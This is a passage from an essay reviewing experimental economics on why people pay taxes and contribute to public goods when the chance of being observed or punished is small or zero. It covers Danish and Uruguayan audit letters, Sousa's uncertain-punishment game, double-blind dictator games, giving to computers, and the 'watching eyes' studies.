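Overweighting small probabilities can't fully explain why people pay their taxes outside the laboratory. Alm reports that US tax officials audited fewer than 1% of individual returns at the time, and that the penalty even for fraud was 75% of the unpaid tax. At those rates, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is above 57%, so overweighting alone could explain compliance only if taxpayers treated a 1% chance as more than half.

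A better explanation is that the audit rate greatly understates how much the authorities can see. Employers and banks report much of people's income, so hiding it is likely to fail even without a full audit. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They explain their results with the standard model of rational evasion, after separating income reported by others from income reported only by the taxpayer.

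The Danish experiment also tested directly whether the size of the chance matters. Officials thoroughly audited half of the sample, and the following year sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter threatening an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and more so when the stated chance of audit was higher. People audited the year before also reported more, presumably because they now thought detection more likely.

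Small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay behaved differently. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with the tax authority to send letters to 20,440 of them. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but they did not respond as they would if they were weighing the chance and cost of an audit. The researchers attribute the response to fear, which leads people to neglect the probability, and compare the way audits deter evasion to the way scarecrows deter birds.

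The Danish letters count against the idea that only the mention of an audit matters, because the mention alone would have had the same effect at every stated chance. The Uruguayan letters count against the idea that taxpayers calculate carefully. Neither experiment used chances spaced closely enough to test the curve, and individual taxpayers may differ from firms.

Some people pay even when the chance of being seen is zero. In Alm and colleagues' experiment, participants still paid a fifth of the tax. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, found that about 23% of taxpayers complied with a German church tax that the church had never enforced, and a letter announcing that there would be no enforcement made little difference. Any response to the chance of being seen comes on top of this baseline.

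### Punishment that may not take effect

A free-rider can escape punishment because nobody notices or because those who notice can't act. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, kept observation certain and varied the chance that punishment would take effect. Under the expected-value rule, this should have the same effect as varying the chance of being seen, because in both cases the free-rider multiplies a loss by its probability.

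In the experiment, 96 participants at the University of Nottingham played a public-goods game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 tokens a round and a marginal return of 0.4. After each round, they saw what each member had given, listed by a fixed identity number. They could then pay one token to take three from another member, up to ten times per member. A ball drawn from a bingo cage decided whether the group's punishments took effect. Players knew the chance that they would, which was 100%, 80% or 20% depending on the session. Failed punishments cost nothing, and their targets never learned of them.

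| Chance that punishment takes effect | Average contribution in round 1 (of 20) | Average over all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 9.0 | 6.8 |

At 80%, players contributed almost as much as when punishment was certain. At 20%, contributions declined from the second round on.

The expected-value rule accounts for this well. Suppose the other three players each give all 20 tokens. A player who does the same earns 32, and a free-rider earns 44 before any punishment. Punishment can't reduce a player's income for the round below zero, so a free-rider can lose at most 44 tokens. At a 20% chance of being seen, the expected loss is at most 8.8 tokens, less than the 12 gained by free-riding. Even the harshest punishment makes full contribution worthwhile only when the chance is above 12/44, or about 27%. Sousa derives a threshold of the same form for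 a two-person version of the game.

In the first round, however, players facing an 80% chance of punishment contributed slightly less than those facing a 20% chance, even though they knew the chance from the beginning. They began to give more than the 20% group only as the game went on. Sousa also found that players gave more the more often punishments had already taken effect in their group, and concludes that people have to experience punishment to fear it. At 20%, a group could expect punishments to take effect in only two rounds out of ten. Sousa cites an experiment by James Walker and Matthew Halloran (2004) in which people played just once, so they could judge the risk only from the stated chance, and uncertainty about punishment made no significant difference to contributions.

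Players assigned more punishment points to free-riders who had avoided more points through luck in earlier rounds. A lucky escape therefore increased what a free-rider stood to lose next time, but not by enough to keep contributions up when the chance of being seen was 20%.

The result also suggests that wanting to look good to the group is not enough to sustain contributions. Everyone's contributions were visible under a fixed number in all three conditions, and in Guo's experiment a number raised contributions about as much as a photograph did, yet contributions did not hold up at 20%. Sousa had no condition without punishment, so a 20% chance may still have raised contributions somewhat. Each condition also had only eight groups.

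### When people can lie about what they gave

Observers may see only what people say they contributed. van den Berg, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation*, with 870 people in China and the United States. Groups of five played ten rounds, with five points each per round. In half of the conditions, players entered both an actual and a stated contribution, and the other players saw only what they stated. The experimenters also varied whether players saw each person's contribution (or claim) or only the group total.

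When players could lie about their contributions, Chinese players misstated 57% of them and Americans 51%. About 60% of participants lied in at least half of all rounds. When reported contributions were reliable, players raised their next contribution by 0.60 points for each extra point that the others had given on average. When reports could be false, they raised it by only 0.27 points. Lying hides free-riders and reduces the credit that contributors get, so it weakens the incentive to contribute much as a lower chance of being seen does.

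Players also gave less after rounds in which the others had exaggerated more, even though they couldn't see the lies. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that players distrusted high claims. Players may also have detected large lies from the size of the pot. The experimenters hid the exact multiplier, which varied between 1.5 and 2.5, so that players couldn't work out the true total. But if all five players claimed to have given everything, the pot should have been worth at least 37.5 points. If it was worth only 25, they could tell that someone had lied, but not who.

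In China, the possibility of lying reduced contributions when players saw individual figures but not when they saw only the total. Among Americans, it made no significant difference in either case, and neither did showing individual figures. The researchers expected reputation to matter more in China because people there place more value on sacrifice for the group. Differences between the samples may also partly explain the results, since the researchers recruited through different online platforms, and 60% of the American participants were men compared with 36% of the Chinese. They also left out about a quarter of the groups because players had dropped out or stopped responding.

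### Proportion, overweighting or mere mention

Tax compliance rises with the chance of being seen, but not in strict proportion to the money at stake. Alm and colleagues' players paid half their tax at a 2% chance of audit, even though evasion was still profitable on average. The size of the chance matters as well as its mention, because compliance rose again between 2% and 10%, and the Danish letters had more effect when the stated chance was higher. The tax results fit best with the idea that people overweight small chances. This would also lead people to contribute when they are probably unseen, as the error-cost theorists describe.

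It is still hard to tell whether compliance jumps between a zero and a 2% chance of audit because people overweight small chances or because they react to the word "audit". Testing a chance of one in a thousand would help to distinguish these explanations. If people overweight small chances, they should pay little more than they do at zero. If they react to the word, they should pay about as much as at 2%.

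With experience, people's contributions seem to move closer to what the true odds justify. Sousa's players at first gave amounts that bore little relation to the stated chance, but ended up contributing much less where punishment rarely took effect. The expected-value rule therefore predicts contributions better in a group that has played for some time than among people facing a risk for the first time. A player who has just learned that others might be watching will probably give more than a small chance justifies, and then give less if nothing happens.

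## Why do people contribute when nobody can see them?

When nobody can learn who gave what, a player following only the expected-value rule would give nothing, but people still give. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) covers 237 public-goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Players contributed 49% of their money on average at the start, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a group would still be giving about 27% in the tenth round.

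Some early giving in repeated games may be strategic, since players can hope to encourage others to give. But people also give in games they play only once, as the Zurich students did when they contributed a third of their tokens.

People may contribute out of a habit that benefits them in ordinary life, or as a precaution in case they have misjudged the situation, as in the error-cost simulations. They may suspect that somebody, most obviously the experimenter, will find out what they did. They may want to think well of themselves, or care about what the other players earn. Or they may not have understood that giving nothing would earn them the most, in which case their contributions are failed attempts to make money.

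Experimenters can try to separate the possible reasons people contribute when nobody can see them by hiding players' identities from the experimenter, replacing the other players with computers, or telling players how to earn the most.

| Reason for giving | Experimenter can't identify players | Partners are computers | Players learn that giving nothing pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or hedge | Little change | Some giving remains | Little change |
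| Suspicion of being seen | Giving falls | Some giving remains | Little change |
| Self-image | No change | Giving stops | No change |
| Concern for others | No change | Giving stops | No change |
| Misunderstanding | No change | No change | Giving stops |

The predictions for habit are the loosest, because they depend on how much a game with computers feels like a game with people.

### Hiding players from the experimenter

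In most "anonymous" experiments the players don't know one another's names, but the experimenter can still work out who gave what. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes a dictator game that Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith designed to prevent this. Fourteen students each take an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes hold ten $1 bills and ten blank slips, and two hold only slips. Each student opens theirs in private, keeps as many bills as they like and puts slips in their place. Even if every returned envelope held only slips, the experimenters couldn't be sure that any particular student had kept money, because two students never had any.

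*Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) reports that only 36% of dictators gave anything under this procedure, and recipients got 9.2% of the money on average. In an earlier study by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 70% gave something and recipients got 24%. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that people give because the experimenter is watching. The two studies differed in other ways too, and when Hoffman and colleagues relaxed the secrecy step by step, most of the individual steps made no significant difference.

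Researchers who changed only what the experimenter could know have generally found no effect on behavior. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, found no significant effect in any of three common games. Vorlaufer (2019), in *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior*, got the same result from 480 people in rural Namibia, although people who had to reveal their decision to the experimenter in person behaved better in one of two comparisons.

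Laury, Walker and Williams (1995) ran the most relevant test in *Anonymity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*. They hid players' identities in a public-goods game from both the group and the experimenter, and players still contributed when the self-interested choice was to give nothing. Players may not have trusted the procedure, but even then, better anonymity should have reduced contributions at least a little.

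Koch and Normann also hid the game from some recipients. Dictators at Royal Holloway, near London, divided £10 using coins and metal discs of the same weight, and the experimenters posted the gifts to people picked at random from British phone directories. In one version, the recipient also got the instructions and could see how generous the dictator had been. In the other, the coins arrived without explanation. With the instructions, 42% of dictators gave something, and recipients got 10.3% of the money on average. Without them, 36% gave something, and recipients got 9.4%.

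With only 36 dictators in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The result still contrasts with Dana and colleagues' study, in which more than a quarter of dictators gave up a dollar to keep the recipient from finding out about the choice. A likely reason is that secrecy from the experimenter had already discouraged dictators who would otherwise have given for the sake of appearances. The remaining third sent money to strangers who would never know that anyone had made a choice. They may have cared about the strangers, enjoyed giving or wanted to avoid guilt, but the experiment doesn't separate these motives.

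### Contributing to a computer

A public-goods game is harder to understand than dividing £10 with a stranger. Because everyone earns more when everyone contributes, a player can easily make the mistake of thinking that their own contribution makes them richer.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 people play with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity. The players fell into the same types as people playing with other people. About half were conditional cooperators, who give more when the others give more. Players who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to contribute more, and passing the usual quiz on the rules didn't guarantee that a player understood.

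A larger study, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), had 845 people in Lausanne play once with humans and once with computers that chose at random. Groups had four members and ρ was 0.4, as in the running example. Players said in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three.

| | With humans | With computers |
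|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Gave nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants were conditional cooperators with humans and gave computers nothing. That figure excludes anyone who gave computers even a little. Among people who cooperated with humans, only 24% gave exactly the same answers for computers, so most made some distinction. Players also answer 21 questions about what they would give if the others gave a certain amount, which encourages them to match it. But that can't fully explain why people give to computers, because when the default answers were zero, 70% of players changed them to give computers money.

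Burton-Chellew and West argue that misunderstanding also explains why contributions decline. In the four-player example with $10 each, a player's own choice changes their earnings by at most $6, while the other three players' choices can change them by up to $12. A player who learns by trial and error will find it hard to notice the $6. The share of the range that a player controls is

(1 − ρ) / ((1 − ρ) + ρ(N − 1)),

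or one third in this case. It is larger in small groups and when ρ is low, so players should learn to free-ride faster there.

Burton-Chellew and West tested how people who didn't understand the game at all would behave by having them put money into a "black box" without telling them that other players were involved. In groups of three where each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player (ρ = 0.4), players controlled 43% of the range of their possible payoffs, and contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Contributions decline similarly in ordinary public-goods games, but these players didn't know there was anyone to be generous to. When players controlled only 11% or 12% of the range, contributions were still just above 50% at the end. In the 237 published games, contributions also declined faster in smaller groups and at lower returns.

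People who care about others could also produce part of this pattern, since a higher ρ makes it cheaper to help and a larger group means more people benefit. Ten games in which ρ was above 1 are harder to explain this way. In these games, contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, yet players began by contributing only 66% of their money. A player who understood the game would hold money back only to keep the others from earning more.

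### Teaching people the game

If people give because they are confused, explaining the game should stop them. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and required them to answer the quiz correctly before continuing. Players then gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed between the two conditions. They conclude that people contribute to humans mainly out of social preferences, and suggest that those who still gave to computers were following social norms.

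Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that substantial giving to computers is itself a sign of confusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of the trained players in the second experiment still answered the question from the 2016 study incorrectly. These players did not recognize that the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round does not depend on what the others contribute.

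Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people wrongly believe their choice can influence the others' choices in the same round. Capraro and Halpern's translucent players believe something similar. Researchers could therefore interpret an apparent failure to understand the game as a belief, carried over from everyday life, that people react to one another's intentions.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, used a more direct test. They told some players in groups of three, with ρ = 0.5, that giving nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. They also warned that anyone who gave more than the others would end up with less. These players gave an average of 8.0 of their 20 points in a one-shot game, while players with the standard instructions gave 9.2. Over ten further rounds, the averages were 7.5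 and 9.1.

With only 93 players, Granulo and colleagues could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.8 points or more in the one-shot game, so the explanation may have had a moderate effect that went undetected. The explanation also didn't significantly improve players' quiz answers, which suggests that some of them hadn't taken it in. But misunderstanding would have to be extraordinarily persistent to account for all of the 40% that informed players gave.

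Confusion about the payoffs makes it hard to treat each contribution as a measure of kindness. It probably accounts for a good part of the first-round average and of the later decline in contributions. How much is uncertain, because people who give to a computer may do so out of habit or a norm of giving as well as by mistake.

### Deciding in a hurry

If people contribute out of habit, they should give more when they have no time to think. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to a public good than players who had to wait at least ten seconds. The difference was about 15 percentage points in the experiment that other researchers later repeated.

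That comparison left out players who had missed the deadline. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories, in which about two thirds of the hurried players took longer than the ten seconds allowed. Across all players, the hurried and delayed groups contributed almost exactly the same amount. Leaving out players who broke the time limits brought back a difference of about 10 points.

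The larger difference is misleading because the minority who answer within ten seconds are not a random subset of players. They may have already decided to give, whereas nearly everyone can follow an instruction to wait. Even if time pressure did raise contributions, that would be weak evidence of habit, because players in a hurry also have less time to work out that free-riding pays.

### Pictures of eyes

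A picture of eyes can't see anyone, so it leaves q unchanged. It might still make people more generous if they react automatically to signs that somebody is watching. Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler (2005) found that dictators gave more when the computer screen showed a pair of stylised eyes. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts (2006) tested the idea in a university tea room, where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much when the picture above the box showed eyes instead of flowers.

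Many positive results followed. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* (2013) lists public-goods and dictator games, charity buckets, recycling and bicycle theft among the settings in which images of eyes seemed to improve behaviour. But *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) reports that several kinds of cue did not increase donations to charity, and cites earlier studies that found no effect in trust and ultimatum games.

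Analyses that combine many experiments have also become less favourable to the idea that images of eyes increase giving. Bradley and colleagues describe one by Nettle and others, in which the images made people more likely to give something but didn't change how much they gave. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) then did two larger analyses and found no overall effect on how much people gave or whether they gave at all.

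Newer studies haven't restored the original claim. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) considered whether results were mixed because eyes affect only some people, particularly the less generous, but they failed to replicate the effect. A 2025 study, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, found that people who imagined eyes gave more to a charity but not to a stranger, at best a much narrower effect.

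Images of watching eyes may discourage bad behaviour more than they encourage contributions. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* (2020) cites a meta-analysis in which such images reliably reduced antisocial acts. A reminder of being watched may matter more for these acts because people can get into trouble if they are seen littering or stealing a bicycle, but usually not for keeping their own money in an anonymous game.

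These results count against the idea that any superficial sign of an audience triggers generosity. They are less relevant to the milder claim that people never fully believe they are unobserved, because someone who knows that a picture can't see them may still wonder whether the experimenter can. The experiments that hid players from the experimenter test that claim better, and they also give it little support.

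### When q really is zero

Concern for others and misunderstanding of the game are the explanations with the most direct support. Players keep giving after researchers explain that it costs them money, and some people in dictator games give to recipients who don't know that a game took place. But many players also give money to computers, which suggests that they misunderstand the game. Wanting to think well of oneself explains the first two findings as well as concern for others does, and no experiment here separates the two motives.

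However, people who care about others don't necessarily consider how much good their contributions do. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that contributions to one-time public goods did not increase when the benefits did. A player who values the others' earnings should give more when each dollar helps them more, but a player who gives out of habit or follows a rule such as "give about half" need not. Habit therefore remains a plausible explanation, although the time-pressure experiments no longer support it.

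For an agent who understands the game and knows that q is zero, only some of these explanations are also reasons to contribute. With no chance of being observed, the agent has nothing to hedge against, and if they have been contributing by mistake, they should stop. They may still care about the other players. In the running example, an agent who values a dollar for someone else at 25 cents still faces a net cost of $3, so they should contribute only if the self-respect they get from acting generously is worth at least $3 to them.

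A selfish agent can still benefit from a general habit of contributing if they often mistake a small chance of being seen for no chance, or if other people would notice them checking whether anyone is watching. But if the agent is certain that nobody can find out about the choice or the checking, neither reason applies, and they should keep the $10.
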